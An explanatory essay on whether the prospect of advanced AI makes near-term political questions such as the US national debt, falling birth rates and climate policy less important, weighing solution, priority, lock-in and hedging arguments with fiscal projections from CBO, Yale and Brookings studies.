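# Does the Prospect of Advanced AI Make Near-Term Political Questions Less Important?

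## The question and the main arguments on each side

Most political argument concerns questions that governments and voters will settle within the next few years, such as how much the state borrows, who holds office, how much tax the rich pay, and whether parents get money for having children. Some people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the world soon think these questions matter far less as a result. They argue that if AI made the economy many times larger, today's debts would be easy to pay, and if it destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to pay them. Others answer that the laws, officeholders and distribution of wealth in place when such AI arrives will shape what follows, and that it may arrive late or not at all.

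A near-term political question here means one that governments or voters decide within a few years, even if its effects last for decades. A pension reform qualifies, though most of its effects may come in the 2050s. Much of the dispute comes from the delay between decision and effect.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Many specialised systems might together transform the economy even if none of them were AGI. If firms were slow to adopt AGI, it might exist for some years before it changed very much.

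Individual writers also define the terms differently. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord reserved "transformative" for AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of scientific progress. An economist who uses the word with growth figures in mind is therefore not forecasting quite the same event as Ord.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. It should be stated as a range of dates with probabilities, because a single year leaves out most of the information. Ord's median is 2038, for example, but *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

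### Why present politics might matter less

The solution argument is that advanced AI will solve a political problem, so effort on it now is wasted. This is right only if AI can solve the problem, the people who control the AI want to use it that way, and the solution comes before the damage is permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, discusses the general strategy of waiting for aligned superintelligence (one that pursues the aims people intend for it) and letting it deal with the problem. Forethought's researchers think the strategy works for some problems and fails for others. In Forethought's summary of the paper, they point out that some challenges will come before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand. The argument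 also looks much stronger for problems caused by a shortage of money or knowledge, such as a disease with no cure, than for those where two groups want incompatible things, such as the dispute over abortion.

Someone can reject all of that and still accept the priority argument, the claim that the stakes of AI are so large that effort should move to it from other questions. The argument assumes that more depends on AI than on the alternatives, that extra effort can change how AI turns out, and that the effort is free to move. *The realpolitik AI*, an essay written in 2025, states it most plainly: "No other political cause matters if we don't succeed at setting a new foundation." The essay proposes a political ceasefire on every issue except the future of democracy in an age of AI. It then recommends stronger checks and balances, a modernised military under better oversight and a more capable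 government, which is a fairly traditional political programme. So even this version of the argument moves effort within politics more than out of it. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar move in his own career. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he now works on "AGI preparedness" because he takes seriously the chance of human-level AI within a few years. The argument is not tied to one political party. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, calls AI perhaps the most important shift of our lifetimes and accuses the political left of denying it.

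According to the unpredictability argument, long-run policy loses its basis because nothing can be forecast beyond the arrival of advanced AI. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner compares this limit to the event horizon of a black hole. He considers a world where AI progress slows sharply, a world where robots of human-level intelligence do almost all the work, and a world where superintelligence takes events in a direction he cannot imagine. Even in the second, he has no idea whether people living like billionaires would have more children or fewer, and he thinks nearly every other social trend is just as uncertain. The argument requires that the transformation come within the period a policy is meant to cover, and that it break the relationships on which the policy relies. Even then, it shows only that the policy's effects after AI arrives are unknown, which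 leaves open the possibility that the policy will still matter.

### Why it might matter as much or more

Lock-in is the fixing of a distribution of power, wealth or values so that later generations cannot easily change it. According to the lock-in argument, advanced AI could make some arrangement unusually durable, the arrangements in place at the time will influence which one lasts, and politics now influences those arrangements. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defends the first premise, arguing that AGI would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that pursue a given set of values for millions of years or longer.

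A standard objection is that the effects of present choices fade over long periods, as most always have. MacAskill replies, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that past flux is poor evidence of future flux, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last forever. A limit that distant makes little difference to someone deciding how to vote. Leicht makes a more modest argument, which doesn't depend on permanent effects, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He holds that sound decisions about AGI require a working democratic process and a state able to carry them out, and that the disruption AGI brings threatens both. If he is right, AI is a reason to care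 about the health of ordinary institutions, even if the effects last only a decade.

The hedging argument is that governments must still make ordinary policy for the case where advanced AI comes late or disappoints, because its date and effects are uncertain. The argument holds only if that case has a real probability, neglecting ordinary policy would do serious harm in it, and the decision cannot wait until the facts are known. Sumner accepts both this argument and the unpredictability argument, and he will not base fiscal policy on the expectation that "we'll win the lottery", although he notes that many AI experts put the odds of winning close to 100%. Ord makes the general case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, where he asks how to plan wisely when nobody knows the date. But he told Wiblin that broad uncertainty does not justify carrying on as usual, because the range of possible dates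 includes early ones.

### What "less important" can mean

People who call a political question less important may mean that its total stakes are smaller, because the outcome will make less difference to the world than they had thought. They may mean that an extra hour or dollar spent on it changes the outcome less than it used to. Or they may mean only that it ranks lower compared with AI, even though it matters as much as before.

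An argument for one of these claims often doesn't support another. The solution argument, if it works, implies that less is at stake in total. The unpredictability argument mostly implies that effort can achieve less, because campaigners who can't tell which way to push will waste much of their effort. The priority argument is only about how near-term political questions rank against others, so it can hold even if every tax and welfare dispute matters as much as before.

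Ranking issues by importance is also much more useful to some people than to others. A donor or a young researcher can pick one cause and leave the rest. A finance minister has to produce a budget this year however important budgets are compared with AI, and a voter holding a ballot has already made the effort to vote. Even if AI matters more, that gives neither of them a reason to decide carelessly.

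### A formula for the dispute

A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives before a policy's effects fall due. Let V0 be the policy's value without such AI, and V1 its value with it, where "value" means the difference between adopting the policy and not adopting it. The policy is then worth

(1 − p)·V0 + p·V1

If advanced AI has a 40% chance of arriving and a policy is worth 100 units without it, the policy's expected value depends on how AI would change its effect. The expected value is 60 if AI would cancel the effect, 180 (60 + 120) if AI would triple it, and 100 if AI would leave it unchanged. In the last case, the value is 100 whatever the probability of AI.

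The same expression can be written V0 + p·(V1 − V0). The prospect of AI lowers a policy's value when V1 is below V0 and raises it when V1 is above, and p only scales the change. Suppose V0 is 100. If two people agree that p is 0.4 but one puts V1 at 0 and the other at 300, they value the policy at 60 and 180, a factor of three apart. If they agree that V1 is 0 but one puts p at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, they value it at 80 and 40, a factor of two apart. So the dispute is mostly about V1, though people arguing in public focus on when advanced AI will arrive.

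People who accept the solution argument set V1 near zero, while those who accept the lock-in argument set it above V0. Someone persuaded by the unpredictability argument may treat V1 as zero on average, because the good and bad surprises are equally hard to foresee, and this gives 60 again. The hedging argument relies on that 60, which is the term (1 − p)·V0 and disappears only if p is 1. The formula does not include the priority argument, which compares the 60 or the 180 with what the same effort would achieve if devoted to AI directly.

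V1 is an average over very different worlds. Suppose a constitutional safeguard turns out to be worth nothing in five out of six futures with transformative AI, and 1,800 in the sixth, where it keeps one faction from taking permanent control. The average is still 300. The lock-in argument can therefore succeed even if lock-in is improbable. This is a strength, but it is also the reason to be suspicious of the argument, because the result depends on a large number that nobody can measure. The formula is also limited because it treats p as fixed. A ban on large training runs or a subsidy for chip factories may change p, in which case the comparison must use one p with the policy and another without it.

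If transformation would cancel a policy's effects, the more distant effects lose more of their weight. Suppose transformation has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. The chance that it has still not arrived after 30 years is 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 0.21, so an effect 30 years away keeps about 21% of its weight. An effect 10 years away keeps 60%, and one 4 years away, the length of a US presidential term, keeps 81%. These results are quite sensitive to the yearly chance. At 2%, the 30-year effect keeps 55% of its weight, and at 10% it keeps 4%. The constant yearly chance is a simplification, since forecasters think transformation is more likely in some years than in others.

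If AI does cancel the later effects of today's policies, long-term policies such as pension reform or measures to raise the birth rate lose the most importance. A benefit that feeds a family this winter loses almost none, so the argument doesn't justify dismissing everyday politics wholesale.

### The rationalist and effective altruist background

Much of the writing on advanced AI comes from two overlapping communities. Rationalists gathered around a few blogs and the forum LessWrong to study how reasoning goes wrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to work out where money and labour do the most good. Both developed a habit of keeping their distance from ordinary politics, and the essays that most shaped this habit do not depend on any premise about AI.

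Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* in February 2007. He argued that people evolved in small groups where the losing side of a political argument might die, so they treat arguments as soldiers and will not desert their own. He advised writers teaching a point about reasoning to avoid contemporary political examples and, if they needed a political one, to use Louis XVI. He criticized a textbook logic puzzle about whether Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, because he thought the example could only distract students and make Republicans feel unwelcome. He also wrote that he was not saying "we should be apolitical", and called politics an important domain for individual reasoning.

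Many readers drew a broader lesson from the essay. Later posts that cite it include *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, from 2012, and one from 2024 proposing that "maybe we should talk about it anyway". Yudkowsky's attitude to elections may have encouraged this reading. In *Long-dreaded politics post*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described him as seeing the US general election as a meaningless popularity contest, a view Aaronson firmly rejected.

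Hanson's *Policy Tug-O-War* followed in May 2007. It pictured policy as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, of which public debate uses a handful. Hanson noted that political scientists can explain 85% of the variation in US Congress votes with a single dimension. Two large teams are already pulling a rope along that dimension. A newcomer will barely move it, and should have little confidence of knowing better than everyone else which way it should go. Hanson advised pulling the rope sideways, where few people resist and few have looked for improvements. On tax, for example, he would not argue about the overall rate or the share paid by the rich, but would ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income. His later *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways* recommended the same tactic as a cure for polarisation.

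Hanson's argument is about effect per unit of effort. It leaves open whether the main contests have enormous stakes, and it may be wrong about effort when a contest is closely balanced. The LessWrong post *Pulling the rope sideways* describes a half-serious trial with a real rope and two teams of six. A thirteenth person seemed to turn the match by joining the weaker team, but when that person pulled sideways instead, the rope bent a little and the teams hardly moved. A commenter gave a better defence of Hanson, arguing that in politics, helping one coalition provokes the other to work harder, while nobody has organised to resist a sideways pull. The rope trial cannot test that claim, and whether it is true will vary from issue to issue.

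Effective altruists had their own reasons to be cautious about politics. In *Beware Systemic Change*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander distinguished struggles of "man versus man" from struggles against nature. Many people like the global capitalism that some reformers want to abolish, but nobody supports malaria. Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in 2022 with effective altruist backing, campaigned on economic growth and preparedness for pandemics and other disasters. The front-runner promised better worker protections and stronger gun laws. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), few locals had heard of Flynn, and his expensive advertising led some to suspect outside financial interests. The forum post *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* concluded from the campaign that the movement had never publicly analysed how political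 change happens, and that its concerns overlapped little with those of American politics.

Outside critics regard this distance as a moral failing. The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) argues that effective altruists dismiss justice movements as ineffective when they lack the means to judge them, and so neglect the political roots of misery and reinforce the status quo. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, replies that the prevailing versions of this critique are mistaken, including the charge that effective altruism ignores root causes.

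The criticism from inside effective altruism is narrower and more telling for the question of AI. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an August 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that most members should stay nonpartisan, since open partisanship can lose them funding, influence and allies. But it argues that avoiding political discussion has left the community with a poor understanding of the US government, probably the most consequential actor for any cause it cares about. For example, the cuts made by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency surprised most members, though they were probably the decade's biggest event in global health. The post also argues that newcomers see nobody prominent discussing politics and infer that it does not matter.

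By 2026 some writers in these circles had reversed the old habit of avoiding party politics. The post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* treats a party contest, the kind of fight Hanson advised people to stay out of, as a possible turning point for AI. One reply objected that AI still has low salience, meaning that people give it little weight when they vote, however much they dislike it.

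## The national debt: can growth from AI replace budget decisions?

Public debt is probably the problem that suits the solution argument best, since it is a shortage of money and advanced AI could create a great deal of money. Elon Musk made the argument in its plainest form on a podcast released on 30 November 2025, when he called AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis". In *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*, Pringle (2025) reports Musk's guess that within three years the output of goods and services would be growing faster than the money supply. Prices might then fall, interest rates would go to zero, and the debt would be a smaller problem. By February 2026 he was more emphatic, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to Fortune, that without AI and robots the United States was "1,000% going to go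 bankrupt", and that nothing else would solve the national debt.

So Musk claims that growth from AI would be enough to deal with the debt and that nothing else would. Yet in 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal staff and spending. When his hosts asked why he had bothered if technology would take care of the debt, he said that he was concerned about waste and fraud, and that he had hoped to buy time for AI and robots to arrive. If that time is needed, he has a reason to care what Congress does in the meantime.

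### How growth shrinks a debt

Governments rarely pay off their debts. They try to stop the debt from growing faster than the economy that supports it, so the figure to watch is debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces in a year. The yearly change in that share is

primary deficit + debt × (r − g)/(1 + g)

The primary deficit is government spending, excluding interest, minus revenue, as a share of GDP. The average interest rate on the debt is r and the growth rate of GDP is g. Both are nominal, meaning they include inflation. When g is higher than r, the old debt shrinks relative to the economy even if the government repays none of it.

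If a government has debt of 101% of GDP (roughly the US figure for 2026), a primary deficit of 2.5% of GDP and an interest rate of 3.5%, nominal growth of 4% a year isn't enough to stop its debt ratio from rising. Growth above the interest rate takes about half a point off the ratio each year, while the primary deficit adds 2.5 points, so the ratio rises by about 2 points. Nominal growth has to reach about 6.1% a year to hold the ratio steady, which means real growth of about 4% if inflation is 2%.

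These inputs are close to the official ones. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget estimates for Congress, projects primary deficits totaling $8.3 trillion for 2027 to 2036 (CBO 2026). That is about 2.1% of GDP, and at that level the growth needed to hold the debt-to-GDP ratio steady falls to 5.7%.

Interest rates are the weak point in any plan to grow out of debt. Faster growth tends to raise them, because firms want more money to invest and households that expect to be richer save less. If r rises by half a point for every point of growth above 4%, the growth needed in the first example rises from 6.1% to 8.4%. If r rises by a full point for each point of growth, no growth rate is high enough, because the gap between r and g never widens. Even then, a boom brings some relief at first, because the government keeps paying the old rate on existing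 bonds until they fall due.

The formula also shows a problem with the mechanism Musk proposes, falling prices. The government owes a fixed number of dollars, so the debt ratio depends on how fast GDP grows in dollars. Suppose real output rises by 10% in a year while prices fall by 8%. Nominal GDP then grows by only 1.2%, and the debt ratio in the example rises by 1.3 points even if the government pays no interest. Fortune likewise objects that deflation would increase the real value of the debt. The problem would disappear if the central bank kept prices rising at 2%, so the objection weakens Musk's mechanism more than his conclusion.

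### What the official forecast already assumes

CBO's baseline projects the budget if current law stays roughly as it is. American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook* reports that in the February 2026 baseline, debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, and the annual deficit grows from 5.8% of GDP to 9.1%. Debt as a share of GDP would pass its 1946 record by 2030. Interest accounts for about $16 trillion of the $24.4 trillion in deficits projected for 2027 to 2036.

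That path already includes some benefit from AI. CBO assumes that, over the coming decade, AI will raise the annual growth rate of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by 0.1 percentage points. This would make productivity about 1% higher after ten years than it would be without AI. CBO has not published a figure for AI's effect in later decades.

AI therefore has very little effect on CBO's baseline, partly because of what a baseline is for. CBO has to give Congress a single projection, and it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so a one-in-ten chance of explosive economic growth would barely change it. The baseline is a better guide to what CBO considers a reasonable basis for a budget than to how large AI's effects might be.

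The Trump administration expects real growth of 3.0% a year, far above CBO's 1.8%, according to the think tank AEI. The evidence up to early 2026 gave little support to such optimism. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that excludes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. On that measure, productivity grew by 0.07% in the year to March 2026. A year's data can't rule out a later boom, especially when the technology is changing this quickly, but in 2026 anyone budgeting for one was doing so before it had appeared in the figures.

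### What a boom would save

In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, modelled the economy and the federal budget over ten years. They considered four scenarios: a broad productivity boom, a boom that disrupts the labour market, a boom centred on health, and a composite of all three. They found that a once-in-a-generation broad boom could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%.

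*AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) gives the saving as $2.2 trillion by 2036. This appears to be the saving in 2036 alone, not a ten-year total, which makes it very large. CBO projects a deficit of about $3.1 trillion for that year, and subtracting $2.2 trillion leaves $0.9 trillion, or about 2% of GDP.

Harris and his co-authors then add effects specific to AI, which could offset more than half of the gain. If AI improves medicine, 3 million more people of retirement age could be alive in 2036, drawing pensions and using Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. About 6 million fewer people might be working, which would reduce tax revenue and increase the need for support. Income would shift from wages to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. Higher interest rates could add around $60 billion to the cost of the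 debt by 2036, and an AI arms race could add over $350 billion to defence spending across the decade. Bove estimates the remaining gain at $1 trillion or less.

Nobody knows whether all of these will happen together, and the first would be very good news apart from its effect on the budget. Harris and colleagues also report that the rate of GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable in their model. Sceptics can point to the offsetting costs, but optimists can fairly reply that even faster growth would far outweigh them.

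In May 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studied how the effect of AI on the national debt depends on jobs. Its economists ran forecasts from a survey of economists and technologists through a small model of the economy. Labour productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years in these scenarios, compared with 1.8% over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*. If displaced workers find new jobs, debt in 2035 is about where it is today. If many leave the labour force and the government gives each of them $5,500 a year, roughly what it now spends per unemployed worker, 44% of the improvement in the debt outlook is lost. If it gives them about $42,000, close to the average value of retirement benefits, two thirds is lost.

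Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, concludes that AI can reverse the rise in debt only if Washington abandons the workers AI displaces. That is a little too strong, because in the scenario where the debt-to-GDP ratio stays level, full employment continues and few workers are displaced. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told Angelo that the outcome depends on the size of the productivity shock and on how much the government must spend in response.

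The fullest treatment is *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner. Elmendorf directed the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) from 2009 to 2015. The economists start from CBO's thirty-year projection and use its earlier work on faster productivity growth to estimate how AI would affect the budget if Congress changed nothing. In three of their four scenarios, annual productivity growth in most of the private economy rises from 1.1% to 1.6%, which makes GDP 16% larger after thirty years. The fourth doubles the extra growth, which makes GDP 35% larger. The scenarios also differ in who gets the extra income and how many people lose their jobs. The economists do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

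| Scenario | Year | Debt/GDP without the extra AI growth | Debt/GDP with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab: full employment | 2035 | 118% | 100% |
| Yale Budget Lab: job losses, modest aid | 2035 | 118% | 108% |
| Yale Budget Lab: job losses, generous aid | 2035 | 118% | 112% |
| Dynan and colleagues: everyone gains in proportion | 2056 | 175% | 136% |
| Dynan and colleagues: only the richest fifth gain | 2056 | 175% | 126% |
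| Dynan and colleagues: the same, with job losses and new jobs | 2056 | 175% | about 126% |
| Dynan and colleagues: double the extra growth, all gains to capital | 2056 | 175% | 126% |

Debt falls further when the gains go only to the rich than when they are shared more widely, because the rich pay higher tax rates.

Estimates for other countries are similar. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, estimates that AI could leave its members' public debt about 10 percentage points of GDP lower by the mid-2030s than it would otherwise be. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Boom Won’t Magically Fix the Debt Problem Facing Major Economies* (2026) adds that this reduction requires both employment and productivity to grow, and that debt would still rise from around 110% of GDP to roughly 150%.

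In the formula for a policy's value, these results mean that V1, the value of deficit reduction in a world with strong AI growth, is lower than V0 but well above zero. However, the scenarios are milder than what people who expect transformative AI have in mind. An economy 35% larger after thirty years would be a good result for an ordinary technology, but it is much less growth than they would expect from another Industrial Revolution.

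### Spending that fails to keep up

In the first AI scenario of Dynan and her co-authors, the debt ratio falls by 39 points. Of these, 30 come from non-interest spending growing more slowly than the economy, 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on the existing debt, and only 2 from tax revenue.

Some of this lag is written into law. Social Security, the federal pension programme, ties a new retiree's benefit to wages but afterwards raises it only with prices, so existing pensioners' benefits do not keep up with wages in a boom. Higher incomes also make some people ineligible for Medicaid, the health programme for the poor. Some of the lag comes from forecasting conventions. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, covers defence, roads, research and much else. The economists follow CBO's practice of letting it rise only with inflation for the first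 decade. With faster growth, it falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

Congress has not usually behaved this way. Dynan and colleagues point out that federal revenue, non-defence discretionary spending, and benefit spending outside Social Security and the major health programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades. Defence spending has shown none for three decades. They conclude that the projected improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

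If Congress let all non-interest spending grow in line with GDP, only about 9 points of the 39-point reduction in debt would remain, and debt would reach roughly 166% of GDP in 2056. The figure would probably be between 136% and 166%, because current law ties existing pensions to prices and may well stay in place.

The same issue probably explains part of the gap between this result and a more optimistic one. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reported a CBO scenario in which an extra half-point of productivity growth held debt at 113% of GDP. The investment firm Apollo suggested that "AI could solve the US fiscal problem". Dynan and her co-authors assume about the same extra growth in their first scenario but get 136%. One difference is that CBO's baseline had worsened by 2026, and another is that CBO had assumed faster growth would not raise discretionary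 spending at all.

So growth would make one budget decision easier, but governments would still have to make it. Freezing a programme's budget in real terms while the country gets richer is much less painful than cutting it, and some voters would think it right for government to shrink relative to the economy. But governments would have to refuse demands for better pensions, hospitals and roads every year for decades. Inflation-adjusted median income in the United States has risen by more than 50% in half a century, and the public is still reluctant to accept higher taxes or lower benefits.

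Musk's claim that only AI can solve the debt is wrong as arithmetic. CBO calculates that returning non-interest spending to its average share of GDP between 1970 and 2019 would cut primary deficits over the next decade from $8.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion. The claim is more plausible if he means that Congress will never choose such restraint. But a Congress that undisciplined would probably also spend the proceeds of an AI boom, and most of the saving from a boom depends on Congress not spending them.

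### When income moves from wages to capital

The other big assumption is that tax revenue will keep pace with GDP. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in 82% of federal revenue in 2026, and the corporate income tax brings in 7%, according to CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, while companies pay 21% on their profits and investors pay at most 23.8% on long-term capital gains, with no tax due until they sell. If AI raises output but a smaller share of the income goes to workers, revenue grows more slowly than GDP.

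In July 2026, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimated how AI could affect federal revenue. In their rapid scenario, GDP grows by 3.3% a year, labour's share of income falls, and federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion (3.3%) higher than in CBO's baseline. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) quotes their finding that the gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. In their slow scenario, revenue hardly changes.

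Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the $216 billion with the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2030. The $2.2 trillion matches the Brookings figure for the saving in 2036 only by coincidence. Ordinary politics can also change deficits substantially. CBO estimates that trade policy changes up to 31 July 2026 added $0.9 trillion to projected deficits over ten years, about four times the annual gain in Yale's rapid scenario.

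ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would erode only if labour's share dropped dramatically and stayed low for many years. ITIF thinks this is very unlikely because displaced workers will find other work. This is a good answer to predictions that the payroll tax will collapse, but it gives less support to the hope that AI will pay off the debt. If labour's share held steady, Yale's revenue gain would be about $430 billion, only a fifth of the 2030 deficit.

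Over a longer period, the tax rate on capital makes a large difference. In their fourth scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume that all the extra income goes to owners of capital. They estimate a tax rate of about 10% on new investments that only break even and 28% on existing assets and unusually high profits. They average the two to get 19%, then lower it to 15% to allow for evasion. At 15%, debt in 2056 is 49 points below the baseline, no better than in scenarios with half as much extra growth. If workers in the richest fifth shared in the gains and all the extra income were taxed at that group's average rate of 25.9%, debt would be 94 points below the baseline, at about 81% of GDP. This is the only case in their paper where debt ends up lower than it is today.

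Congress could raise taxes on capital, and booming profits and a large deficit would give it an obvious reason to try. That would still be a budget decision, and a fiercely contested one, because it would also affect who owns the gains from AI. Dynan and her co-authors warn that delay could rule out some options, because the people who profit from the boom would gain political power along with their wealth.

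### Growth beyond the models

A believer in transformative AI can reply that these studies consider too small an effect. Half a percentage point of extra productivity growth is what one might expect from a good new technology, while Musk is talking about machines that do nearly everything. He would be right if, for example, nominal GDP grew by 20% a year, the average interest rate on the debt rose to 8%, and the primary deficit stayed at 2.5% of GDP. Debt that starts at 101% of GDP would then fall to about 51% in ten years, with no tax increase or spending cut.

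The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 19.5% instead of 8%, the debt ratio would rise by 2 points a year despite very fast growth. Rates might go very high, because investors who can earn large returns by building data centres and robots will not lend to the government for much less. Dynan and colleagues note that CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth. They add that foreign capital might hold rates down, or that a long boom in computing and energy investment might push them up. A sudden boom would help the Treasury most, because investors would already hold bonds issued at low rates. If they saw the boom coming, they would demand higher rates before it arrived.

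Tax revenue could also grow more slowly than output. A Brookings framework for taxation in the age of AI describes a hypothetical later stage in which AI systems run AI companies and reinvest most of the surplus in more data centres and power plants. These companies would show little taxable profit, pay little in wages and sell little to human consumers, so current taxes would raise little from them.

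As a rough example, suppose GDP doubles and the added output produces no tax. Federal revenue, now 17.5% of GDP, falls to under 9%. If spending stays the same in dollars, the primary deficit halves as a share of GDP, from 2.5% to 1.25%. If spending keeps pace with GDP, the primary deficit rises to over 11%. The second outcome may be unlikely, because voters would probably compare public services with their own living standards, not with the output of data centres. But it shows that even doubling the economy does not settle the debt without some decision about tax and spending.

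Extreme growth would make budget decisions much easier. Dynan and her co-authors calculate that paying every person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest. That is about 16% of present GDP, but it would be only 5% of an economy three times the size. The government could then support displaced workers and still pay its creditors, provided it could tax the machines' output. The solution argument therefore holds in that scenario, and the case for ignoring the debt depends on how likely the scenario is and how soon it might happen.

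### What waiting costs

There is a serious argument for waiting even if the odds are uncertain. If AI will make future people much richer, it seems unfair to ask poorer people today to pay more tax for their benefit. Dynan and colleagues consider this by imagining a planner who divides consumption between generations. The planner might want people to consume more now because future generations are expected to be richer. But AI may also raise the return on investment, which is a reason to save more. The economists conclude that this reasoning does not settle whether governments should run larger or smaller deficits.

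The cost of waiting for a boom that does not come is easier to estimate. In the example with 4% growth and a 3.5% interest rate, a government that acts now can stop the debt ratio from rising by cutting its primary deficit by 2 points of GDP, or about $640 billion a year in the United States. If it waits ten years and the boom does not come, its debt would reach 121% of GDP, close to CBO's projection of 120% for 2036. To get back to 101% over the following ten years, it would have to improve its primary balance by 3.9 points, about twice as much.

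If the government only wanted to hold debt steady at the higher level, the effort would be no greater than before, as long as interest rates stayed below the growth rate. Delay would then do fairly little harm, which may be one reason governments favor it. But a larger debt makes a country more vulnerable if rates rise. One extra percentage point on the average interest rate costs about 1% of GDP a year when debt is 101% of GDP, and 1.75% when it is 175%. Over thirty years, interest on CBO's path comes to $99 trillion, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Seven Key Takeaways from the Congressional Budget Office’s February 25, 2026 Projection* (2026). The foundation, which campaigns on the national debt, also funded the Brookings study.

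Interest rates may well rise just as AI disappoints. The News reports that an economist named Khang thinks AI will most likely lift US growth to an average of 3% a year through 2040, in which case he expects debt of around 120% of GDP by the late 2030s. If AI disappoints, he expects 180%, because growth would slow and nervous investors would push up borrowing costs. A government that had relied on the boom would then face lower revenue and higher interest payments at the same time. One economist in the same report sees AI as a way to gain time to put public finances in order, whereas Musk wanted to cut spending to gain time for AI.

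Even so, Musk's prediction of certain bankruptcy is doubtful. The United States borrows in its own currency, dollars are still in demand worldwide, and the Federal Reserve can buy government bonds. Fortune notes that these advantages reduce the risk of outright default. Higher inflation, or hurried tax increases after a jump in interest rates, seems more plausible. Some deadlines will also arrive before the argument about AI is settled. CBO projects that the main Social Security trust fund will run out in 2032, after which the programme can pay only what it collects unless Congress changes the law.

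Sumner's view that one should not budget for a lottery win fits these figures, though a government can still plan for the possibility of a boom. Dynan and her co-authors suggest starting some policies on a small scale now, or passing laws that take effect automatically if unemployment or capital's share of income crosses a set level. Congress could take a similar approach to the debt by passing a gradual tax increase that lapses if growth stays above some threshold for several years. If the boom came, taxpayers would have paid slightly higher taxes for a few years, and if it didn't, the adjustment would already have begun. Elmendorf told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with what AI will do to federal taxes and spending.

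## Falling birth rates and climate change: problems that unfold over decades

Falling birth rates and climate change have their effects much more slowly than a budget deficit does. A child born in 2027 will start work in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and a gas power station that opens that year may still be running in the 2060s. Many forecasts put advanced AI well before those dates. If no one can forecast anything beyond its arrival, policies on births and emissions should be among the first to lose their justification.

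### How fast births are falling

Demographers usually measure fertility as the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime at current birth rates. A population with low mortality needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can become mothers. The global threshold is a little higher because mortality is higher in poor countries. *UN agency* (2026), a Philippine news report on the UN Population Fund's latest figures, gives a global rate of 2.2, so the world is already at or near the threshold.

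The population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls below that line, because the large generations born earlier are still having children while their own parents are still alive. The UN (2024) expects growth from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak much sooner, in 2056, at about 9 billion, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026). The UN might have narrowed the gap this year, but budget cuts have delayed its next edition until 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

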